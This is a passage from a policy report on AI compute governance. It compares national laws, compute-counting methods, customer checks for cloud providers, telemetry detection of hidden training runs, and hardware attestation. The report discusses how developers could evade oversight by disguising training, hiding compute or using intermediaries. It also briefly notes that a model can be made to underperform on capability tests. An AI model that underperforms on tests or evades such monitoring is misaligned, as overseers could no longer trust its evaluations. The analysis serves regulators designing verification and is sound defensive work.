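Article 78 is the most detailed confidentiality clause of any law in the table. It requires authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and classified information. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Other countries could copy this clause even if they disagreed about the threshold. However, the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military,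 defense or national security purposes, so a state's own most sensitive computing stays outside the scheme.

The AI Act doesn't require compute providers to identify customers or report their training runs. Other EU laws regulate data centers for different reasons. The Energy Efficiency Directive, for example, requires those with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year. These reports could help officials find large sites, but they don't show who is training what. The Commission's planned Cloud and AI Development Act is mainly about building European capacity and is not law. The EU therefore has to rely on developers' own accounts of their compute unless it asks for further evidence.

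### California, New York and South Korea

California nearly regulated compute providers directly. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer that rented enough compute to train a covered model. They would also have had to record the customer's business purpose, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

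Its successor, SB 53, left those duties out. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

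SB 53 protects secrets in two ways. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. The incident reports and risk summaries that go to the state are exempt from its public-records law. The state therefore has more information than the public but less than the developer. The developer decides first what to redact, and no compute provider supplies an independent figure to check the developer's disclosures against.

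New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws could still change for political reasons. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers unlawful or burdensome, though an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, but a model must meet further criteria, including the use of advanced technology and a significant potential effect on people's lives. Companies that qualify must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so there is little evidence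 yet of how strictly officials will enforce the law or how much detail they will demand.

### China

China's published AI rules set no compute threshold. Developers of public chatbots and similar services must register their algorithms with the government and undergo security assessments. Compute providers have duties under more general laws. The Cybersecurity Law requires real-name checks for network access and several other online services, and requires network operators to give technical support to police and state-security agencies. In 2025, China's industry ministry published a plan to connect computing centers through common standards and identifiers. The plan is meant to put spare capacity to use, but a common identifier for each computing resource could also make national oversight easier.

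In October 2026, China proposed its own denial rules. The draft would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

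The Chinese draft would let a foreigner use a restricted model over the internet as long as the model itself stayed in China. The US rule, by contrast, restricts remote use of the chips because remote access gives the customer much of what owning them would.

### One data center under several laws

A data center in France might rent 5,000 H100s to a European subsidiary of a Chinese developer. The developer is training a model above 10^25 operations and plans to sell it in the EU. The AI Act allows the training but requires the developer to notify the Commission. The US rule requires the operator to get a US license to supply that much compute, even though neither company is American. If the developer releases the model in California and the run exceeds 10^26 operations, SB 53 may apply too.

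The safety laws rarely contradict each other. A developer can usually satisfy all of them by following the lowest threshold and the shortest deadline, though it must still write several versions of the same report. Denial laws are harder to reconcile, both with each other and with safety laws.

The November US license rule may conflict with China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which forbids organizations to help carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" by foreign states against Chinese companies and lets those companies sue. The French operator could face a lawsuit in China if it cuts off its customer to comply with the US rule, and could lose access to US chips if it continues without a license. It is not yet clear whether a Chinese court would apply the 2021 law to the US rule, but better record keeping can't remove the risk for an operator with assets in the US and China.

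China's draft export control list could conflict with foreign AI safety laws. The EU can demand documents about a model's design and training. If China finalizes the list and it covers the same technical details, a Chinese developer might need the Chinese government's permission before giving the EU those documents. An exemption for confidential reports to safety regulators would largely remove the conflict.

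US rules require the operator to establish who ultimately owns its customer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may ask for the evidence. But French or Chinese law may restrict sending some of those records abroad, depending on whose data they contain and where the operator keeps them.

Denial rules may also weaken safety oversight, even where the two don't conflict. A customer may hide behind intermediaries if it could lose its chips when an operator learns who owns it, and a false name makes safety records less useful. A developer might also hesitate to tell a safety regulator about a large run if it expected the report to reach an export-control agency. Article 78's limits on sharing reduce that fear in the EU, but the operator's customer file can still be used for both safety oversight and export control.

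## Can compute be counted the same way everywhere?

Regulators in different countries can compare or add up their records of a training run only if they count its operations in the same way. The basic arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to agree on which operations count as training and how fast the chips actually ran. Different answers can put the same run on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

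### Counting from the chips

The hardware method starts with the machines. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak achieved

Chips never run at their peak speed for a whole training run, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, puts the share of peak speed achieved at 20% to 60% for language models.

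Suppose 15,000 H100s, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. They would perform about 1.15 × 10^26 operations at peak speed and about 4.6 × 10^25 at 40% of peak.

To use this method, a regulator needs the number and type of chips, the hours of use and the average share of peak performance the chips reached. The compute provider's billing records contain everything except the last figure, which only some providers can measure. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably quantify a workload's compute without seeing the customer's code or data.

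The method works for any training technique, but it can't easily separate two tasks that share a chip. It also leaves out work done on someone else's hardware, such as when a developer pays to use a rival's model to generate training data. Full logs would be unwieldy because large clusters have frequent hardware failures. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has one about every 30 minutes, so they suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster.

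### Counting from the model

The other method starts with the model's design. For a dense model, which uses all its weights (also called parameters) on every piece of text, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 19.2 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.92 × 10^13), or about 4.6 × 10^25 operations. This matches the hardware estimate at 40% of peak.

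A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula should include only those. The formula also leaves out the extra operations that very long texts require, though the effect is often small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues calculated 3.8 × 10^25 operations with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a more detailed method.

The model method requires more sensitive information. Only the developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, and it may consider both trade secrets. Even if the developer discloses only the compute total and the number of parameters, a regulator can work out the approximate size of the training dataset by division.

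The two methods usually give similar answers. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both, because a large gap could reveal an error or missing compute. If a regulator can get only one estimate, they prefer the hardware one, which is simpler and exposes less about the model.

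### The same run above and below a threshold

The example run could fall above or below a threshold of 10^26 operations, depending on who calculates it. A provider that knows only how many chips it rented out, and for how long, would calculate 1.15 × 10^26, while the developer would report 4.6 × 10^25. Both could be honest, but if they report to different governments, officials might mistake the difference for evasion.

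The peak figure is an upper limit, calculated as if the chips were never idle and the customer used them all for one training run. A common standard could let providers use the figure for screening, as long as nobody treats it as the final count.

Peak speed also needs a definition. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 list 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, twice the figure in the example. The higher figure applies when the chip uses sparsity, a feature that Nvidia says doubles standard performance by exploiting a particular pattern in the network's calculations. Training doesn't usually benefit from sparsity, and the European Commission uses 989 trillion. Using the higher figure would give an estimate of 2.3 × 10^26 operations at peak speed for the same run.

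Published estimates already differ in this way. Heim and colleagues estimate that a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would take 60,000 H100s, which implies a peak speed per chip about a third lower than the Commission's. At the Commission's peak speed, and with chips still running at 34% of peak, about 38,000 would be enough.

### Converting between legal units

The H100's total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 is its 16-bit speed in trillions of operations per second (989) multiplied by the bit length (16). The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit work, but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, from the law firm Perkins Coie, equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which also comes to about 15,800 each.

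The table converts the main legal thresholds into H100s. The training figures assume a 90-day run at 40% of the 16-bit peak.

| Threshold | What it measures | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP (US remote-access rule) | Capacity supplied to covered companies | 760 |
| 10^20 operations per second (revoked US order) | A cluster's theoretical speed | 101,000 at 16 bits; 51,000 at 8 bits |
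| 10^25 operations (EU) | Total training compute | 3,300 for 90 days |
| 10^26 operations (California, New York, South Korea) | Total training compute | 33,000 for 90 days |

Converting the speeds in the first two rows into training totals requires knowing how long the run lasted and what share of peak speed the chips achieved. At 40% of peak, 760 H100s would take just over a year to reach the EU threshold and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The US remote-access rule therefore covers much smaller operations than the safety laws do.

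TPP avoids the ambiguity about number precision, but it ignores memory, which also affects how useful a chip is for AI. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory and the same processing performance, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* from IFP, a US think tank. US officials limited both TPP and memory bandwidth when they opened a route for some chip exports to China in January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

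### What counts as training?

A formula for counting compute is useful across borders only if everyone counts the same work. Developers now do much more than one long training run. They adjust the model with smaller datasets (fine-tuning), train it on text written by other models (synthetic data), and let it attempt tasks and learn from its scores (reinforcement learning). They also run many experiments that they later abandon.

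The most detailed official answers are in the Commission's guidelines. A 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, covers some of the same questions.

| Question | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the original developer | Include | No explicit rule, but developers need report only the best variant of a model in a fixed period, such as six months |
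| Generating synthetic data | Include if the data are not public, even for samples the developer rejects | No explicit rule |
| Discarded runs | Exclude | Exclude |
| Reinforcement learning | Include under the general rule, but exclude the training of separate scoring models | No explicit rule |
| Number precision | Count every operation equally | Count every operation equally |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Exclude | Exclude |
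| Running the finished model for users | Outside the definition of training | Outside the guidance |
| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | Simplifications that change the total by less than 5% |

The Forum's 5% error limit covers operations that a developer leaves out to simplify the calculation, while the Commission's 30% limit covers the whole estimate, including uncertainty about a run that has not finished. A developer could report 8 × 10^24 operations to the Commission in good faith when the true number was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. The Commission wants notifications to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method, so officials can at least see where the uncertainty comes from.

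Synthetic data causes the clearest disagreement. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute used for all 100. But it does not count compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. A developer could apparently lower its count by publishing its synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any reusable synthetic data. They argue that the same dataset can train many models, much like text written by people, and that counting this compute would treat companies that make their own data differently from those that buy it.

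In reinforcement learning, the total can depend heavily on whether the compute used to generate training data is counted. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play, because the moves depended on the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

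Combined models pose a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and merges them into a mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's guidelines appear to count all the compute behind the combined weights, for a total of 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest component, 10^25 operations, because merging may add little capability. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this approach to hide compute.

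Laws also differ in how they treat fine-tuning. The EU guidelines treat any further training by the original developer as part of the same model, and set separate rules for other companies that modify it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model if fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

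### Does training compute still track risk?

Legislators chose training compute partly because developers can estimate it before a model exists, and partly because more compute has generally produced more capable models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that this relationship is breaking down. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the long initial run, accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers now gain much more from later training on reasoning and synthetic data, and from distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Rules often leave out some of the compute these methods depend on. The Commission, for example, excludes the compute used to train the model being imitated.

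Training after the initial run can also improve a model a lot with little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this later training, and Erben and colleagues describe the improvement in reasoning as disproportionately large. They also cite an experiment in which extra training, using about 2% as much compute as the original training, raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%. This result comes from one test, and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than larger ones.

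A model can also perform better if it computes for longer before answering each question. This does not change its total training compute, so two models with the same total may differ greatly in what they can do.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 about two and a half years from now. A regulator would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover models with the same abilities.

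But lowering the threshold would bring in many more models, and the EU may already have too many to examine closely. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but the threshold was still 10^25 in early December.

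Supporters reply that a threshold does not need to measure risk precisely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based on capabilities, but accepts compute for now as one of several reasons to test a model directly. However, regulators can't test a model's capabilities before it is trained, and a developer can make the model underperform on the tests. Thresholds could also be based on training costs, but these are harder to define than the number of operations, and the price of compute keeps changing.

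This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, because a closer review can clear them, but not for dangerous models below it, which may never get one. In the EU, the Commission can partly remedy this by designating smaller models, but a law that relied on compute alone would have no remedy.

The weakening link between compute and risk matters less for other uses of compute records. An inspector checking a developer's report against its provider's records needs an accurate count of operations, whether or not that count predicts how dangerous the model is.

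### No formal standard yet

There appears to be no formal international standard for compute accounting, and no clear sign that a standards body is drafting one. Erben and colleagues found no standardized method that covers different model designs and ways of training. The European Commission's guidelines are the nearest official substitute. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so developers that sell in the EU have a strong reason to follow them.

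The Commission and the Forum already agree on counting operations equally at every precision and excluding discarded runs and repeated calculations. A first international standard could adopt these rules. It could also specify the peak speed for each type of chip and require reports to state whether a figure is an upper limit or an estimate of actual use.

Countries will find it harder to agree on how to count compute for synthetic data and merged models, and new training methods will keep raising similar questions. They could avoid some of these disputes by having developers separately record the compute used for initial training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and data generation. Each government could then add up the parts that its own law covers. But a breakdown reveals more about how a developer builds its models than a single total does, and it often can't be verified from the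 provider's hardware records.

Even a precise standard would make reports comparable only if developers reported honestly. *FLOP Around and Find Out*, an online essay, notes that today's thresholds depend entirely on developers' own reports. Rival governments could not assume that everyone complied, so an agreement between them would also need a technical way to estimate the size of a training run.

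## How much must a compute provider reveal about its customers?

Regulators can use a provider's billing records to work out the maximum possible size of a training run without seeing the customer's code or data. They may also want to know who owns the customer and what kind of work it is running, which takes more information. A common standard could specify the least revealing record needed to answer each question and leave everything else with the provider.

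### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues described five layers of provider data, which differ in what they can show and what they can expose. Providers already hold the first three layers and sometimes the fourth, which covers individual machines (nodes).

| Layer | What it can show | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Who is renting the chips, and from where | Staff names, identity documents, bank details, login locations |
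| Billing | The most compute the customer could have used | The size, timing and cost of its projects |
| Cluster | Whether machines are working on one job, and probably what kind | How the developer divides a model among chips; busy and quiet periods |
| Node | How hard each chip is working, for a closer count of operations | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Code and data | Which dataset, model or safety test the customer used | Most of the developer's trade secrets, and any personal data in the training set |

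Billing data can rule out most customers. A company that rents 50 chips can't train a frontier model on them, so the provider needs more revealing data only about its largest customers.

Compute providers often collect more identity information than oversight requires. Some record a user's device, language, time zone and cookies from previously visited websites. Cookies reveal little about who owns a company, so a minimal standard could leave them out.

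Providers often take cluster and node measurements to improve their services, according to Heim and colleagues. If providers also used those measurements for oversight, they would have to explain the new use in their terms of service and, for any personal data, justify it under privacy law.

### Identifying large customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim adapted KYC checks from banking in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Their scheme would cover customers that use at least as much compute as was used to train the leading models, which in 2023 were GPT-4 and Claude 2. The scheme was mainly for cloud companies, but they suggested governments could extend it to firms that develop AI on their own chips.

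Providers would usually know about such customers in advance, because orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and go through a sales team. If a customer's use grew gradually, the provider would add up the customer's chip-hours and receive warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers use far less compute than a frontier developer. But they noted that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because of the experiments involved. A customer could therefore cross the threshold even if none of its final training runs did. Crossing it this way justifies checking the customer's identity, but not reporting that it has trained a frontier model.

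The provider would collect a corporate customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and governing documents, and the names of its directors and board members. It would ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it. It would also identify key staff and beneficial owners, the people who own at least 25% of the company or have substantial control over it. For each person, it would record any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. The provider would check these details against official registers and keep a record of whether it granted or refused access.

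The 25% cutoff would not satisfy every government. Under the US remote-access rule, for example, BIS expects data centers to look for any ownership or control by people in the listed countries. A common standard could have providers record the size of each owner's stake so that each country could apply its own cutoff, but those records would then name many more investors.

Egan and Heim also wanted providers to report customers that matched a government's "high-risk" profile. Some of their suggested warning signs are clear, such as appearing on a sanctions list. Others are open to interpretation, including unclear funding, a board with significant ties to a "country of concern", or a request for much more compute than current leading models use. Almost any developer planning the next frontier model would make such a request. A test of foreign ties could also flag a company because a director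 holds a research post abroad.

These profiles are poorly suited to harmonization because the US and China would each probably list the other as a country of concern. They could still agree on how to record a company's ownership and let each government decide which owners are a concern.

### When should a provider report?

A provider with 10,000 customers, five of which use more compute than the threshold, could report on all 10,000, on those five, or only on the customers it suspects of breaking a rule.

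Reporting on every customer would give the regulator 10,000 files. The regulator could then combine a customer's accounts at different providers and study trends, but nearly all the files would be about customers that will never train a frontier model. Egan and Heim rejected such broad coverage because it would burden industry and produce too much information to be useful. Anonymous totals would be enough to study most trends.

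A threshold would cut the number of files to five. Companies would know in advance whether the rule covered them, and the regulator could compare the provider's figures with the developer's own report. But developers would have to reveal large projects even when nobody suspected them of doing anything wrong. The regulator could also miss a customer that stayed below the threshold at each of several providers.

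Egan and Heim suggested a cryptographic method called private set intersection to help with that gap. Two providers run a joint calculation on their customer lists and learn only which customers appear on both. If each has 40 large customers and they have three in common, neither learns the names of the other's remaining 37. The method needs a shared identifier, such as a company registration number, because it could otherwise miss a customer whose name the providers spell differently. Governments could also help by saying whether competition law allows such comparisons. US antitrust agencies have already said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

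Reporting only on suspicion would reveal the least. Heim and colleagues suggested that a provider could contact the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. But if a provider reported nothing, the regulator would struggle to tell whether its customers were obeying the law or it wasn't looking for violations, especially if the provider and developer were the same firm. Providers in different countries might also disagree about what counts as reasonable grounds.

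If providers relied on automated checks, they could often suspect innocent customers. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high. If the example provider screened all 10,000 customers at that error rate, it would wrongly flag about 500. If it tested only the five largest, it would usually flag none by mistake.

The best arrangement is probably for the provider to send a short notice about each customer above the threshold and release further details only on reasonable suspicion or a lawful order. Heim and colleagues suggested that US providers could send reports on a customer in an allied country to that country's government, if that government shared some information with the US. The customer's own government would then have the reports, and other governments would see only what the agreement allowed.

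### A minimal common record

A record for this combined system could separate what the regulator needs to know about every large customer from what it needs only in an investigation.

| Field | In the notice to the regulator | Kept by the provider for a lawful request |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Legal name and company registration number | Contract and contact details |
| Owner | Ultimate parent and its country; date and result of the identity check | Individual owners' names, stakes and identity documents |
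| Hardware | Chip type and the largest number in use at once | List of machines |
| Time | First and last month of use | Detailed billing records |
| Compute | Total operations, marked as an upper limit or an estimate | Calculation behind the total |
| Place | Country of the data center | Address |
| Purpose | Training, serving a model or other work, as the customer describes it | Fuller description, including any subletting |
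| Workload check | Consistent with the stated purpose, inconsistent or unclear | Scores from the check |

The customer could see its whole record and correct mistakes. Other providers would learn only whether they shared a customer. Foreign regulators would receive a notice only under an agreement. The public would see national totals only if there were enough customers to hide each one's share.

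The notice includes the largest number of chips in use at once because the total amount of computation can be misleading on its own. Heim and colleagues recommended estimating both the total and the rate of computation. A customer that does only part of a training run with one provider may have a small total there but still compute at a rate typical of a very large run.

A notice about the 90-day run on 15,000 H100s would list the company and its parent, the chips, the months, the country and an upper limit of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It would not include engineers' names, street addresses, datasets or parameter counts. Even a minimal record like this needs strong confidentiality rules, because a competitor that obtained it would learn that the company had probably trained a large model, and at roughly what scale.

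### Can outside measurements identify training?

A provider can fill in most of these fields from contracts and bills. The workload check is harder because the provider has to judge what the chips are doing without looking at the code.

Training a model leaves physical signs that serving it does not. During training, chips adjust the model's parameters as well as run text through it, and chips sharing a job regularly stop to exchange results. This cycle affects power use, memory use and traffic between chips.

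Several experiments tested whether these signs were enough. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured current with a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to look for differences from the work an operator had declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter measuring the power of a whole facility.

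| Study | Hardware | Work tested | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia GPU types, up to eight chips together | 1,404 runs: 867 training, 352 running finished models, 185 other | 98.2% of samples classified correctly | 3.06% of non-training samples |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One Nvidia H200 | 930 ordinary recordings of 17 models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% of recordings classified correctly | Part of the remaining 3% |
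| Kimpson | One Nvidia H200 | 62 runs over 23.4 hours, with one small model | At least 99.9% of training samples flagged | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | None (simulation) | 200 five-minute traces with a main training run and 200 without | At least 96% of training traces detected | 1%, set in advance |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different samples and asked different questions. The single alarm in 8.8 hours is also a weaker result than it seems, because the chip was idle for most of that time and spent less than half an hour generating text.

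A more useful test is how well each method handles unfamiliar work. Rahman and Tajdari found that their classifier averaged 97.6% accuracy on ordinary workloads left out of its training data. When trained on eight GPU types, it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth. But a classifier trained on a single type often did poorly on others, particularly when it was trained on consumer chips and tested on data-center chips. Providers would therefore need to pool examples from many kinds of hardware.

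Gargiulo and Kulp measured their 97% accuracy on models that were new to the classifier, but always on the same chip. Kimpson later tried two of their published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. One wrongly labeled as training every sample of prompt processing, in which a model reads the user's text. The other made that mistake in only 2.4% of samples. A regulator could not have known from the original accuracy figures which classifier would work better.

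Kimpson's method works without examples of forbidden work. The operator declares everything it plans to run, the inspector records samples of it, and the detector flags anything that looks different. The detector correctly flagged all prompt processing when the samples did not include any. But after learning from about four minutes of recordings in one session, it also flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so inspectors would need samples from several sessions. An alarm means only that the work is unfamiliar, and it could be a harmless scientific calculation. The method also requires customers to declare all their work, which may reveal more about their business than a simple check for training would.

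A facility's total electricity use reveals little about what the facility is used for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which does not by itself distinguish it from other industrial sites. Kimpson and colleagues instead looked for a power pattern characteristic of training, which they modeled as a rise and fall about once a second. Other regular work, such as processing a large batch of prompts, may produce a similar pattern and cause a false alarm. They have not yet tested the method on measurements from a real data center.

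A day contains 2,880 half-minute samples, so a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would produce about 88 flags a day for a chip that never trained anything. Providers can reduce false alarms by acting on a pattern of results instead of a single flag. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the scores from a full day, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run.

All these methods can become less reliable when someone tries to disguise training. The largest real system in the four studies had eight chips, while frontier developers use tens of thousands. The evidence supports using the checks to decide which customers need a closer look, but not to impose penalties automatically. Heim and colleagues proposed a suitable process in which the customer declares its work, software compares the declaration with the measurements, and staff follow up on unclear cases.

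### What the measurements give away

Rahman and Tajdari describe their counters as privacy-preserving because the counters don't read weights, training data or settings. This is an advantage over inspecting code, but their experiment tested how well the readings identify training, not what else someone could learn from them. For example, memory use gives a rough idea of a model's size, and months of activity readings could show when a company started a major project or how busy its services were.

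More detailed signals can reveal a customer's models and data. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of models and to reconstruct users' text. An instrument installed to check compliance could collect the same kinds of signals. Heim and colleagues warned that some machine-level measurements might expose details of a customer's data.

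One safeguard is to take readings less often. Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, and accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%, although it dipped to 92.1% at an intermediate rate. A standard could therefore ban the fastest sampling with little loss of accuracy. Their study did not test whether slower sampling hides a model's design, so regulators shouldn't assume that it does.

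The readings cannot be too coarse. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a facility meter worked well if it took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, or with averaging over a full second, detection fell to about a third because the readings blurred the rhythm of training. Meters that filter out fast changes would need about 3.4 readings a second.

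Rahman and Tajdari succeeded with one reading a second because they had nine counters on every chip rather than one meter for a whole site. A standard would have to choose between faster readings from a site meter and slower, more detailed readings from chip counters. The site meter probably reveals less about any one customer, but it may not show which customer is training.

Reducing the readings to an average can also remove information needed to distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training tasks on one type of chip and measured how much calculation each did per unit of data it moved. About 35% fell within the range typical of training. The classifier needed data on how activity changed over time to distinguish these tasks from training.

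Processing the readings on site protects secrets without reducing the detail of the data. Nine counters on 15,000 chips, read every second for 90 days, would produce about a trillion readings. The provider's software could analyze them inside the data center and send the regulator one of three results: consistent, inconsistent or unclear. The same software would be as accurate there as in a government office. However, the regulator would need assurance that the provider was running the agreed software on genuine readings. Hardware attestation might provide that assurance.

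A regulator that does not trust the provider could install its own probe instead. Gargiulo and Kulp note that this would require physical access to the chips and probably continuous monitoring on site. The result would be more trustworthy, but an outsider, perhaps from a rival country, would get a detailed view of the data center. Processing the raw signals on site matters even more here, because otherwise the inspector would leave with them.

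Keeping data only briefly limits the damage if someone steals it or a government later demands it. Rahman and Tajdari got 98.15% accuracy from five seconds of readings, almost the same as from 30 seconds. A provider could therefore delete the raw readings soon after each check and keep only the scores.

If providers deleted detailed readings immediately, investigators could not later recheck a disputed result or apply a better classifier to old readings. A standard could require immediate deletion when the result matched the customer's declaration, and a short, fixed period of encrypted storage when it did not. The customer would then have time to challenge a false alarm, and the provider would keep detailed readings only for disputed cases.

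## Can a developer prove compliance without showing code, data or model weights?

Outside measurements can suggest that a group of chips is training a model, but they can't show which model it is, what data the developer used or whether it ran a required safety test. An inspector could find out by reading the developer's files, but those files contain its most valuable secrets. Several techniques are meant to let an inspector check these things while the files stay private.

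Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the party showing that it follows a rule the prover and the party checking the verifier. The prover declares its computing work, and the verifier then has to establish four things:

- The declared work is what the prover claims. For example, a training run really used the stated code and data.
- The declared work follows the rules. For example, the model passed a required test.
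- The known data centers did no other large-scale work.
- The prover has no large hidden data centers.

A prover that wants to cheat will target whichever of these checks is easiest to evade, so a scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check. The techniques in this section mostly help with the first three checks. Finding hidden data centers depends more on tracking chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer would cover all four checks, so if one layer failed, the others could still catch a violation. Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against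 a government determined to keep its staff quiet. All six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and smaller ones could escape them.

### Protected areas on a chip

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) keep the machine's operator from reading code and data by encrypting them in memory. Running workloads this way is called confidential computing. A regulator also needs to know which software is running inside the TEE, and can find out through attestation.

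When the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key stored in the chip. A regulator can then check the signature and compare the hash with the hash of software it has already inspected.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) distinguishes attestation from secure boot, which stops a chip from starting software that the manufacturer has not approved. Secure boot requires only a public key that nobody can overwrite, while attestation requires the chip to keep a private key secret. Anyone who extracts that private key can forge signed statements.

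An AI chip could use attestation to certify how a developer produced a model. The certificate would link the model's hash to the hashes of its training code and data. Software approved by both the developer and the verifier could then run in a protected environment, check whether the data followed a rule, and release only the result. The verifier would learn that the model came from that code and data and that the data followed the rule, without seeing the weights, code or data.

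A certificate covers only the work the prover chose to certify. Baker and colleagues suggest closing this gap with permanent secure boot, which would force every chip to run software that logs all its work. They list the design of that software as an open research problem, partly because a prover could disguise its models and data.

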